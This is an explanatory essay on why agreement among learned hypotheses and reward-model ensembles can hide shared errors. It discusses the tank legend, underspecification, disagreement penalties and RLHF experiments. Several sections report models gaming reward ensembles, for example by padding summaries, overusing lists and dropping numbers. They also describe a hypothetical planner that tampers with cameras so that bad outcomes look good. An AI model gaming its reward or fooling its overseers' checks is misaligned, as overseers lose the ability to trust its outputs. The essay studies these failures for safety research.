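# When every hypothesis that fits the data agrees and is wrong

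## What agreement among learned hypotheses is supposed to show

People who build machine-learning systems often cannot write down what they want a system to do, so they give it examples, such as labeled photographs or pairs of answers marked to show which one a person preferred. The system learns a rule that fits the examples. Usually many rules fit, and they give different answers on inputs unlike any of the examples. One long-standing proposal in AI safety uses this disagreement as a warning. The system keeps several rules that fit, compares their answers on each new input, acts when they agree, and asks a person when they do not.

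The proposal treats agreement among learned hypotheses as evidence that their answer is right. A short proof supports this inference under certain conditions. Outside those conditions, all the hypotheses can agree on a wrong answer, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

### The tank story and inductive ambiguity

The usual illustration is a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and the network then sorted another 100 photographs without a mistake. When the Pentagon tried it on its own photographs, the results were no better than chance. The researchers' tank photographs all came from cloudy days and their photographs of trees alone all came from sunny ones, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny days.

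The tank story is probably untrue. Kaufman (2015), in *Detecting Tanks*, traced it to a 1992 paper by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, which already called it a legend and gave no source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of retellings that contradict one another. In some, the tanks were photographed under clouds, in others they were photographed in sunshine, and in one the network relies on the angle of the shadows. The essay's best guess at an origin is a question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about real research on finding tanks in aerial photographs. The published account of that research mentions no failure, and the group's image processing discarded absolute brightness anyway.

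Classifiers can fail this way, though. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, deliberately built the flawed dataset, with tanks on bright days and forests on dark ones, and fine-tuned a modern image classifier on it. The classifier separated the training images perfectly. When it ranked new images without the same bias, the end that should have held tanks held more pictures without tanks than with them. In a milder case, computer scientist Tom Dietterich's laboratory photographed different insects on different days, and its classifier told them apart by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides.

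A person shown the tank photographs might have noticed that the labels could mean several things. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* has this person ask, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" An inductive ambiguity occurs when the examples support more than one plausible idea of what the labels stand for, and the data needed to choose between them are missing. The article proposes that a system should notice the ambiguity and refer it to the user.

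That differs from the usual practice of asking about borderline cases. A learner that had settled on brightness might show its user images of random pixels at medium brightness. The user would label them all "not a tank", and the learner would end up with a more precise threshold for brightness, which is the wrong concept. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) puts identifying inductive ambiguities first on its research agenda, on the grounds that a system learning human values must recognise when its experience is too limited for a critical decision.

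### Hypotheses, consistency and underspecification

A hypothesis is a function that gives a label or a score to any input, and it is a candidate for the rule the designers want. "Tank if the photograph is dark" is a hypothesis, and so is "tank if the photograph has a tank in it".

A hypothesis is consistent with the data when it fits the labelled examples about as well as any other rule does, so that the data give no reason to reject it. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, put this exactly. Let F be all the rules a model can express, and let the risk L(f) of a rule f be its average loss on the kind of data that supplied the training examples. The consistent rules are then

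F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε },

where ε is a small tolerance. If the loss counts mistakes and ε is 0.01, a rule that mislabels one photograph in 200 belongs to the set and a rule that mislabels one in 20 does not. Holding back some photographs from the same source as a test cannot decide between the rules in the set, because for small ε they label those photographs almost identically. The tank researchers in the story did hold back half their photographs, and it told them nothing about the weather.

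A learning problem is underspecified when several rules fit its data equally well but differ on other inputs. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same way, because it has infinitely many solutions, with no basis for choosing among them. Statisticians had already studied underspecification under names such as "Rashomon sets" and "predictive multiplicity". D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) then showed how common it was in working systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They retrained models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. The models scored similarly on held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal what a model relies on.

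Underspecification does harm mostly through spurious features, which are properties that correlate with the right answer in the training data but not in general. Lee and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung. Many of these patients already have a chest drain, so a classifier can score well by detecting the drain, but it then does worse on untreated patients.

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, and each model is called a member. For example, five networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same photographs form an ensemble with five members. Designers use ensembles as a stand-in for the set of rules consistent with the data, which is far too large to list.

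The same idea applies where the output is a score. A reward model is trained on many human comparisons, for example between two summaries, and learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Another system is then used to find outputs with higher scores. The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n outputs, say 16 summaries, and keeps the one with the highest score. With an ensemble of reward models, each summary gets several scores, and a wide spread among them is a warning, as conflicting labels were in the tank case. Some designers also subtract a penalty that grows with the spread, which favours outputs the models agree on, whether or not the models are right.

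### The unanimity guarantee

Let C be the set of consistent hypotheses, and suppose the true rule f* is in C. If every rule in C gives the answer y to some input, then f* gives y as well, so y is correct by definition.

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) built a learning strategy on agreement among hypotheses. It answers when all the rules that fit the data agree and declines otherwise. They proved that no other strategy with a guarantee of zero error can answer more often.

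*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) works out the principle for a system that turns questions into database queries. Suppose the system has to learn which word produces which symbol from three examples: "area of Iowa" goes with {area, IA}, "cities in Ohio" with {city, OH}, and "cities in Iowa" with {city, IA}. "Ohio" has to produce OH and "Iowa" has to produce IA, but the symbol for area could come from "area" or "of", and the symbol for city could come from "cities" or "in", so exactly four mappings fit. All four produce {area, OH} for the new phrase "area of Ohio", so the system answers. For the word "area" alone, two mappings produce the area symbol and two produce nothing, so it replies "don't know".

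The guarantee can hold even when some labels are wrong. If at most k symbols in the training answers are wrong, the system can keep every mapping that fits to within k errors. The true mapping stays in the set, but the set is larger and agrees on fewer inputs. Khani and colleagues also tried a version of the system on GeoQuery, a collection of 880 questions about American geography. It recovered the full query for 59 per cent of the test questions and made no errors among its answers. They concede that their modelling assumptions are false for real language, so the lack of errors is a result on one dataset that the theorem does not explain.

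A related framework adds a person who resolves the doubtful cases. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) set it out in *Knows What It Knows*, and *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains it as a game. Someone picks a true rule from the learner's set of hypotheses. Inputs arrive one at a time, and for each the learner must either estimate the probability of a label or declare the case ambiguous. The learner loses if an estimate misses the true probability by more than a set margin. Each time it declares a case ambiguous, it uses up a query and sees a human label. To decide which to do, the learner compares the predictions of the hypotheses that have done well so far. It answers if they lie within the margin of one another and asks if they do not, and it drops hypotheses that the new labels count against. It can win with high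 probability and a limited number of queries when the hypotheses form a small finite set or a simple linear family.

Richer families of rules force the learner to decline more inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that, for a finite set of rules, the share of inputs the learner must decline shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the number m of examples grows. They found no such guarantee for infinite families. Even with linear classifiers, which split the inputs by a straight boundary, some distributions of data force a learner that must make no errors to decline every input. Neural networks are a much larger family than linear classifiers, so in practice designers compare a few trained networks instead of the full set.

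Recent work still considers every hypothesis that fits the data, but draws the hypotheses from a smaller family. Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, starts from a fixed network that turns each image into a list of numbers and considers every final classifying layer whose output changes only gradually as those numbers change. The method gives an answer for an image when all such layers that fit the labels must agree on it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, labels for 50 of the 10,000 test images were enough to force agreement on about 80 per cent of the test set. Khosravani states that this certifies agreement, and that correctness needs further assumptions, such as that the fixed network keeps the classes apart. If the network's numbers recorded brightness but lost the outlines of tanks, every final layer would lack that information too, and the certificate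 of agreement would still be valid.

### Three ways the premise fails

Agreement guarantees a correct answer only if the true rule, f*, is among the hypotheses that the system compares. The models must therefore be able to express f*, training must find it, and the labels must be consistent with it.

Learning theorists call the requirement that a learner be able to express the correct rule realizability, and it is a strong one. According to MIRI's talk, it will not hold in realistic settings, because a learner's hypotheses have to fit inside the learner and the world is too large to fit. In an extreme case, a tank detector receives only the average brightness of each photograph. Every rule that fits its data is then a rule about brightness, and these rules will all wrongly agree that a photograph of a tank in full sunshine contains no tank. Taylor and colleagues point to a variant of the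 query game that handles some failures of realizability, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules.

A model may also be able to express the true rule and never learn it. The proof speaks of all the rules in C, whereas an ensemble holds a handful that one training procedure happened to produce. Training favours simple, conspicuous features, and Lee and colleagues note that this bias persists in an ensemble because each member has it. The tank classifier that Leask and colleagues built shows how this looks. Ordinary training settled on brightness, yet their method then found a second classifier that sorted the unlabelled images correctly, so a rule for tanks had been within reach. (Their post shows sorted pictures and gives no error rates.)

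Khani and colleagues could safely check an infinite set of mappings by comparing just two, but only because they drew the second at random from a region extending in every direction in which consistent mappings can differ. Changing a random seed doesn't guarantee variation in all those directions. It does produce some variety, as D'Amour and colleagues found, and will expose some ambiguities, but not those where every training run prefers the same feature.

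Labels can be systematically wrong, and then the true rule does not fit them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a system that plans actions by predicting what cameras will show. Some plans lead to catastrophes that look fine on camera, for instance because the plan includes tampering with the cameras. A person who labels futures from the camera images will mark these as good. The consistency test then keeps "looks good on camera", which fits every label, and discards "is good", the rule the designers wanted. Allowing k errors helps little, because a k large enough to readmit the true rule also admits many others, and the system may then decline almost everything.

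This can happen even when the labels are correct. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctors could use information missing from the image, so a rule that used the ink predicted the diagnosis better than any rule based on the lesion alone. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and expect identically trained models to share it, whereas models in an underspecified problem may diverge. An ensemble can reveal that divergence but not the shared failure.

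### Why right and wrong agreement look the same

If five networks have all learned to detect tanks by brightness, their disagreement is zero both when they correctly label a tank under cloud as "tank" and when they wrongly label a tank in sunshine as "no tank".

With scores the reason is a matter of subtraction. Write member i's score for an output x as

f_i(x) = q(x) + s(x) + e_i(x),

where q is true quality, meaning how good the output is by the standard the designers intend, s is the shared error that all members make alike, and e_i is the error specific to member i. The difference between two members' scores is e_i(x) − e_j(x). True quality and shared error have both dropped out, so the spread is the same whether s is zero or enormous. Adding members gives a better estimate of the spread and leaves s where it was; five hundred brightness detectors agree as readily as five.

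Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement. If two members label the same photograph differently, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement guarantees a correct label only if f* is among the members, and their outputs cannot establish that. An outside label can settle a particular case. For example, one correctly labelled photograph of a sunlit tank would count against all five networks. But a system that collects labels only where its members disagree will never collect one for that photograph, because all five networks agree on it.

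## How a penalty on disagreement can steer an optimiser towards shared errors

A designer who uses several reward models must combine their scores, because an optimiser needs one number for each output. Cautious combining rules lower an output's score when the models disagree about it. This protects against outputs that only one model scores too highly, but it also steers the optimiser towards outputs on which all the models agree, including some that they all score too highly because they share the same error.

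### The combining rules and what they assume

The simplest way to combine the members' scores is to take their mean. This works well if the members overestimate as often as they underestimate, because their errors then largely cancel. But Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, point out that a very high score from one faulty member raises the mean even if the others are accurate, so an optimiser can still exploit that member's mistake.

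Taking the minimum score is the most cautious rule, because it overestimates an output only if every member does. However, one undeserved low score can rule out a good output.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also tried the median of the members' scores. The size of the extreme members' errors doesn't affect the median, and it remains reliable as long as only a minority of members overestimate the output.

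The fourth rule subtracts a disagreement penalty:

score = mean − λ × SD.

SD is the standard deviation, or how far the members' scores typically lie from their mean, and the designer chooses the number λ. The rule is based on the assumption that when the scores are widely spread, their mean is probably too high. Coste and colleagues instead subtract λ times the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation and so counts wide spreads more heavily.

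*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a commercial recommender, trained with this penalty, that arranges products, live streams and videos for shoppers. Its training scores for clicks, orders and sales are an ensemble's mean prediction minus 0.01 standard deviations. The paper calls the penalty a heuristic and states that it does not correct a bias shared by all the members.

Every rule except the mean needs the members' scores to share a zero point. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only how much better one answer to a prompt is than another, so adding 10 to all its scores for that prompt would fit the comparisons equally well. The mean would still rank the answers in the same order, but the minimum would in effect exclude the shifted member. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards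 zero.

### Three outputs and three members

Suppose three members score three outputs. Output A is good but unusual. The members were trained on little like it, so their scores scatter around its true quality of 1. Outputs B and C are bad, with a true quality of 0. One member greatly overrates B, and all three overrate C by the same amount.

| Rule | A (1.4, 1.0, 0.6) | B (4, 0, 0) | C (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | Winner |
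|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.90 | B |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | A |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.90 | C |
| Mean − 0.10 SD | 0.97 | 1.14 | 0.90 | B |
| Mean − 0.25 SD | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 | A |
| Mean − 0.50 SD | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.90 | C |

The standard deviations are 0.33 for A, 1.89 for B and zero for C. B starts 0.33 ahead of A, but each unit of λ lowers B's score by 1.56 more than A's, so A overtakes B at λ ≈ 0.21. A starts 0.10 ahead of C but loses 0.33 per unit of λ, while C loses nothing, so C overtakes A at λ ≈ 0.31.

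A stronger penalty helps at first because B's high mean comes from one member's error, which also produces a wide spread. Once B can no longer be chosen, strengthening the penalty further only does harm, because it lowers A's score for errors that already cancel in the mean.

The range of λ that selects the good output can also vanish. If the members' scores for A were twice as spread out, at 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2, B would win for λ below about 0.23 and C above it. If every member gave C a score of 1.1, C would beat A under the mean alone and under every penalty. The designer sees only the scores, and a later section proves that a shared error cannot be detected from them, so the designer cannot tell where the useful range lies.

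Penalising the variance widens the range of λ for which A wins, here to between about 0.10 and 0.94, because squaring makes B's spread count much more heavily than A's. Ranking by the median picks A without any tuning, but only because a minority of B's scores are wrongly high. If most were wrongly high, as with scores of 4, 4 and 0, the median would be 4.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested a filter related to the penalty at several strengths. They trained a small language model on medical questions, with two other language models judging its answers. When the judges' ratings of an answer differed by more than a set threshold, the filter stopped that answer from influencing the training. On 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a medical test, the model scored 0.266 before training and 0.314 after training without the filter. It scored 0.330 when the filter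 removed 5 per cent of the answers, 0.301 at 9 per cent and 0.251 at 14 per cent, which is lower than its score before training.

The rise and fall resembles the example but is weak evidence for the same mechanism. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to a lack of training signal when the filter removes too many answers. The loosest filter, which removed 2 per cent, gave only 0.273, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of the pattern. The researchers do warn that the filter can discard answers where one judge correctly spotted a danger that the other missed, and that it does not remove the judges' shared biases.

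### One formula behind several rules

Most of these rules began as rules of thumb. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a language model against a reward model.)

They treat the score r of an output as uncertain. With an ensemble, each member's score is equally likely to be the right one. An imaginary adversary may then change these probabilities to make the expected score as low as possible. The adversary pays a price of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. Its best move is to multiply the probability of each score r by e^(−r/β) and rescale the results so that they sum to one. This gives low scores more weight.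 The expected score plus the price then comes to

r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the members.

When β is very large, the adversary can barely change the probabilities, and r̃ is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and r̃ becomes the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, r̃ is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is Coste and colleagues' penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Choosing a rule therefore means choosing how strong an adversary to guard against and what shape to assume for the uncertainty.

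With β = 1, the formula gives 0.95 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.90 for C, so A ranks first. The variance penalty with the matching λ of 0.5 gives B a score of −0.44, lower than any member gave it, because B's scores are far from normally distributed. The penalty is also noisy in small ensembles, since Hahami and colleagues calculate that with only five members the variance estimate is typically off by about 71 per cent.

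C gets 0.90 whatever the value of β, because the formula penalises only disagreement and every member gives C the same score. When all the members give the same score r, the formula reduces to −β log e^(−r/β), which is r. The adversary can only move probability between scores that some member gave, because the divergence is infinite for any other score. No member gave C its true value of 0, so the adversary cannot assign any probability to that score.

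### Worst-case planning in inverse reward design

An earlier version of cautious planning used several reward functions to make up for a designer's oversights. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who tests a robot on maps of grass and dirt. The engineer writes a reward function that sends the robot quickly to a target and keeps it off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the engineer had not thought of.

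The robot treats the written function as evidence of what the engineer wanted. A function that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour on maps without lava, so tests on those maps give no reason to prefer either. The robot samples plausible reward functions and applies the minimum rule to routes. It scores each route by the lowest reward that any sampled function gives it, then chooses the route with the highest score. In simulations on small grid maps, this robot avoided lava that a robot that took the written function literally drove through.

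A second experiment gave the robot two sensors. Both identified the terrain correctly during the tests, so the engineer's function could have relied on either. On the new maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Reward functions based on different sensors now disagreed about the lava, and the robot went to the real target, where the sensors agreed.

The robot avoided the lava because its two sensors made different mistakes. If lava had looked like the target to both, every plausible reward function would have given lava the target's reward, since the functions receive only the sensor readings. The worst-case route could then have led into the lava.

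Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a giant pot of gold, much as a strong penalty rejects output A. The set of possible functions must contain a good approximation to the true one. They also model the engineer's mistakes as independent and leave systematic ones to future work.

### What the penalty cannot reach

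The three outputs are a special case of the earlier split of a score into true quality q, shared error and member-specific error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, call the two errors c and u_j. Leaving aside constant offsets, member j's score is

r_j = q + c + u_j,

Suppose that c and the u_j average zero over the outputs, that they are all independent of one another, and that every u_j has the same variance, Var(u). For an ensemble of J members, the error of the mean score is c plus the average of the u_j, so its variance is

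Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Disagreement is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. As before, q and c cancel, so only the u_j contribute and the expected disagreement is

((J − 1)/J) × Var(u).

Only the first expression includes the shared error. When Var(c) is large and Var(u) is small, the members mostly agree but the ensemble is unreliable. An ensemble of many members with a large Var(u) and no shared error has an accurate mean, even though its members disagree a great deal.

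In these terms the penalised score is q + c + (the average of the u_j) − λ × (the SD of the u_j). The weight on c does not depend on λ. As λ grows, only outputs with a small SD can score highest, and the ranking among those depends mainly on q + c. An extra point of shared error then raises the score as much as an extra point of quality.

Even the penalty's effect on member-specific errors depends on how those errors are distributed. If the u_j are normally distributed with the same variance for every output, their average and spread are statistically independent. A wide spread then doesn't indicate that the mean is too high, and the penalty only adds noise to the choice. The penalty helps when the errors are skewed, as with B, or when some outputs have much larger member-specific errors than others.

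In Coste and colleagues' training runs, the penalty confined the optimiser to outputs on which the members agreed. The researchers trained a language model against five reward models and tracked the variance among the scores. When they made a quarter of the preference labels wrong to imitate human inconsistency, the variance grew about two and a half times when the model was trained on the mean score, but by about 20 per cent with the penalty. In their set-up, the penalty also produced better outputs than the mean, as one would expect where much of the error is specific to one member.

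The error that models share can be larger than the error that differs between them. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six language models play survey respondents from 12 countries and compared their answers to 60 questions with those of real people. About 58 per cent of the variance of the errors was common to all six models. Zerhoudi then used the real answers from seven countries to estimate the shared error on each question, and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five countries. The average error fell from 19 to 13 percentage points, while the disagreement among the models stayed exactly the same.

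### Selection among many candidates

Those variances describe outputs drawn at random. An optimiser picks the output with the highest score, and a high score often comes with an unusually large error. Afrin and Shihab put a limit on the damage when best-of-n picks the winner of K candidates by their mean score. The overstatement is the amount by which the winner's mean score exceeds its true quality. Its expected value is at most

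√(2v log K),

where log is the natural logarithm. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the error of the mean, Var(c) + Var(u)/J. Otherwise v is a number large enough that big errors are at least as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with variance v.

The winner's overstatement cannot exceed the largest error among the K candidates. For any positive number t, e^(t × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(t × error) over all K candidates, and that sum has an expected value of at most K × e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the expected largest error is at most (log K)/t + tv/2. Setting t = √(2 log K / v) minimises this expression and gives the bound.

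The bound leaves out any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Such an error makes the winning score too high, but it raises the other answers' scores equally, so it cannot change which one wins. Similarly, Zerhoudi found that about 65 per cent of the shared error was the same in every country and so cancelled out in comparisons between two countries.

To see the effect of adding members, suppose each member's error has variance 1 and the errors of any two members have correlation 0.6. Then Var(c) is 0.6 and Var(u) is 0.4. With K = 32 candidates, the bounds are as follows.

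| Ensemble | v | Bound on expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 1.00 | 2.63 |
| Four members, correlation 0.6 | 0.70 | 2.20 |
| Infinitely many members, correlation 0.6 | 0.60 | 2.04 |
| Four independent members | 0.25 | 1.32 |

An infinite ensemble with a correlation of 0.6 has the same error variance as 1.67 independent members, so four independent members do far better. More search can also cancel the gain from extra members. Increasing the number of candidates from 32 to about 320 raises the infinite ensemble's bound to 2.63, the same as for a single member with 32 candidates.

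These figures are upper bounds, and actual errors can be smaller. Afrin and Shihab simulated normally distributed errors for 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates. The average largest error never exceeded 79 per cent of its bound, and the average overstatement never exceeded 56 per cent of its bound. The loss that matters most to a user is the gap in true quality between the winner and the best candidate. The bound on this loss is twice as large, but the simulated loss stayed below 12 per cent of it.

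The guarantee is weaker when the optimiser learns from the scores, but it still holds if each new candidate's error obeys the same limit given everything the search has seen so far. Afrin and Shihab say that this condition can fail when training changes the system that produces the outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues describe how this can happen and observed several reward hacks of this kind. Ensembles tend to report uncertainty well near the cases that separate good from bad in the training data, but underestimate it far from them. Training can move a language model's outputs into those distant regions, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly argues that a panel of judges can share a bias towards long answers or familiar phrasing, and that repeated optimisation against the same panel can expose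 it.

The cautious rules beat the mean in some of Coste and colleagues' tests, but two other direct comparisons found little difference between rules. Afrin and Shihab gave five reward models and judges 32 candidate answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems and compared six rules. The plain mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and the penalised mean for 13 each, and the best single member for 9. None of these differences from the mean was statistically clear. The test was hard for any rule because only 3 per cent of the candidate answers were correct. Eisenstein and colleagues also found small differences on summaries and helpful dialogue, with the mean usually at or near the top.

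### What more members converge to

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a more encouraging result about large ensembles, for a language model that maximises the mean score of n reward models minus a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. If the reward models are unbiased, the true quality of the language model's outputs approaches the level it would reach with a perfect reward model as n grows. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so using four times as many reward models halves the bound on the gap.

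The theorem treats the members as independent draws from the reward models a training procedure could produce, for instance with different random seeds. The members are unbiased if the average score over all those possible models equals true quality for every output, which means that c is zero everywhere in the notation above. The 1/√n rate matches the standard deviation of the averaged member-specific errors, √(Var(u)/J).

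If the procedure's average score differs from true quality, the ensemble converges just as fast, but the language model approaches the behaviour with the highest biased average score. For example, it may write long answers if the reward models tend to overrate them. The constant in front of 1/√n can grow exponentially as the designer relaxes the penalty for straying, so strong optimisation may need a very large ensemble even when the average is unbiased.

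## What happened when systems were optimised against ensembles

The ensembles in the experiments below have between two and ten members, far fewer than a theorem about large ensembles assumes. Language models optimised against them have usually produced better outputs than models optimised against a single reward model. Some also learned habits that the ensemble rewarded but the designers did not want. In those cases the ensemble's score kept rising, and only other measurements showed the failure.

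### Members with separate pretraining

Developers pretrain a language model on a large body of general text and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Most ensembles of reward models start from one pretrained model, and the members differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. To get more variety, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from different seeds at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built ensembles of five, some whose members were pretrained separately and others whose members shared the same pretraining.

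There were three tasks. In TL;DR, a language model summarises Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness it writes an assistant's next reply in a conversation. The reward models for both learned from human comparisons of two outputs. In XSum/NLI, the language model summarises news articles, and the reward models score whether the article supports the summary.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out examples. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation across the models.

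| Size | TL;DR | Helpfulness | XSum/NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| Large | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| XL | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

The models' scores differed more on outputs that one of them had selected. When an XL model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88, against 0.67 for an ordinary summary. Models that shared its pretraining gave the same picks 2.63, and models with separate pretraining gave them 2.35. The gain over an ordinary summary was thus 89 per cent as large when scored by models with shared pretraining, and 76 per cent as large when scored by those with separate pretraining. This means an ensemble with shared pretraining misses some of the overstatement that a more varied one would detect.

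Eisenstein and colleagues compared the ensembles using a larger T5 reward model as an evaluator. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the evaluator scored the selected output above one from the original language model. These are the win rates for XL reward models, with the members' scores combined by their mean.

| Selected by | TL;DR, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
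| One reward model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Five with shared pretraining | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Five with separate pretraining | 90.0 | 81.6 |

The gain is moderate. On TL;DR, an ensemble of five separately pretrained large models reached 85.0 per cent, about the same as a single XL model, which has slightly fewer parameters than the five combined.

Reinforcement learning moved the outputs further from their starting point than best-of-n did. Designers usually restrain it with a drift penalty, which grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and its original version. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated each run with penalties of different strengths. For Helpfulness and base-size reward models, cutting the penalty to a quarter lowered the evaluator's average score from 1.43 to −0.35 with a single reward model, and from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining.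 An ensemble whose members were pretrained separately held up best, but its score also declined eventually, rising from 1.51 to 1.75 when the penalty was halved and then falling to 1.22 when it was halved again. With XL reward models, the evaluator's score for both kinds of ensemble kept rising as the penalty weakened, even at the weakest setting tested.

### Habits that the whole ensemble rewarded

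A rising average can hide outputs that nobody would want, so Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes in the trained language models' outputs and tracked five of these changes during training. They did this for an ensemble of separately pretrained large reward models and for each of its members used alone.

In Helpfulness, about 8 per cent of the answers in the human comparisons were lists. When the model was trained against the ensemble, roughly 50 per cent of its answers were lists. The share was similar when it was trained against three of the ensemble's five members individually.

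In TL;DR, summaries became twice as long under the ensemble, and the longest passage they shared with the original post also doubled in length. In XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and quickly lost their numbers under every ensemble member. Leaving out numbers is an easy way to avoid getting them wrong, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that this strategy is also why ensembles gave only small improvements on that task. Because summary length changed in opposite directions in the two tasks, the cause was what the reward models had learned for each task, not a general effect of reinforcement learning.

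The human labels contained signs of some of these habits but not all. The summaries people preferred were slightly longer and copied slightly more, and training greatly exaggerated both tendencies. Lists were equally common among the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected, so there was no existing preference for training to exaggerate. A designer who had searched the labels for features associated with approval would have found length but missed lists.

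The sharp departures from the preference data fit the researchers' explanation that the members extrapolate alike far from their training data, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. The evidence that the members agreed is also indirect, because it comes from separate training runs against different members, which produced the same habits. The researchers expect similar failures from other ways of estimating uncertainty that don't account for how far an output lies from the training data. One example is Monte Carlo dropout, which gets several predictions from a single network by switching off random parts of it.

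### A more favourable result with synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in the same year. They found that cautious rules for combining the reward models' scores practically eliminated overoptimisation, in which further optimisation raises the combined score but lowers true quality.

The researchers got their labels from a model instead of people. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used the results to train five much smaller reward models, most often with 44 million parameters each. The five shared their pretraining and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The gold model also measured the true quality of the optimised outputs. Many of the experiments used the noisy labels described earlier, where the researchers had flipped a quarter at random.

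In best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with flipped labels. The gold score did not start to fall under the minimum or the variance penalty, even at 12,500 candidates, but it did under the plain mean when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only with a small drift penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced output quality.

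This contrast is more surprising because these ensembles were the less varied kind by the standards of Eisenstein and colleagues, and the search was far more intense. Best-of-n moves the outputs by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 8.4 for 12,500 candidates and 3.2 for 64.

The source of the labels is a more likely explanation. The gold model was used both to label the members' training data and to score the results, so anything it overrated counted as quality. If it scored long answers too highly, the members would learn to do the same, the language model would write longer answers, and the gold score would rise, even though a person might see the extra length as padding. The flipped labels were also random, so they did not favour any one feature, whereas human mistakes can be consistently biased. Flipping labels made the five members disagree much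 more from the start, as one would expect if it mainly added errors specific to each member, which an ensemble can catch.

The studies also measured reinforcement learning differently. Coste and colleagues tracked quality and drift during a single run, so each point on their curves is a partly trained model. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate model roughly to convergence for each strength of the drift penalty. They point out that a partly trained model may not have reached the highest reward available at its level of drift. Their own models therefore had more opportunity to find outputs that the ensemble overrated.

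Other favourable results have the same limitation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) achieved the benefit with less compute by using one reward model with three output layers instead of three complete models, but it also treated a larger reward model as the ground truth.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with identical settings and data, and found that their scores for the same answer about who created Superman varied widely. Their method strengthens the penalty for drifting from the starting model wherever the scores vary. In a simulation with three possible responses, it reduced the chance of ending up worse than the starting model from 39 per cent to 0.15 per cent. They also proved that a simplified form of the method is no more likely than the ordinary one to produce this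 outcome.

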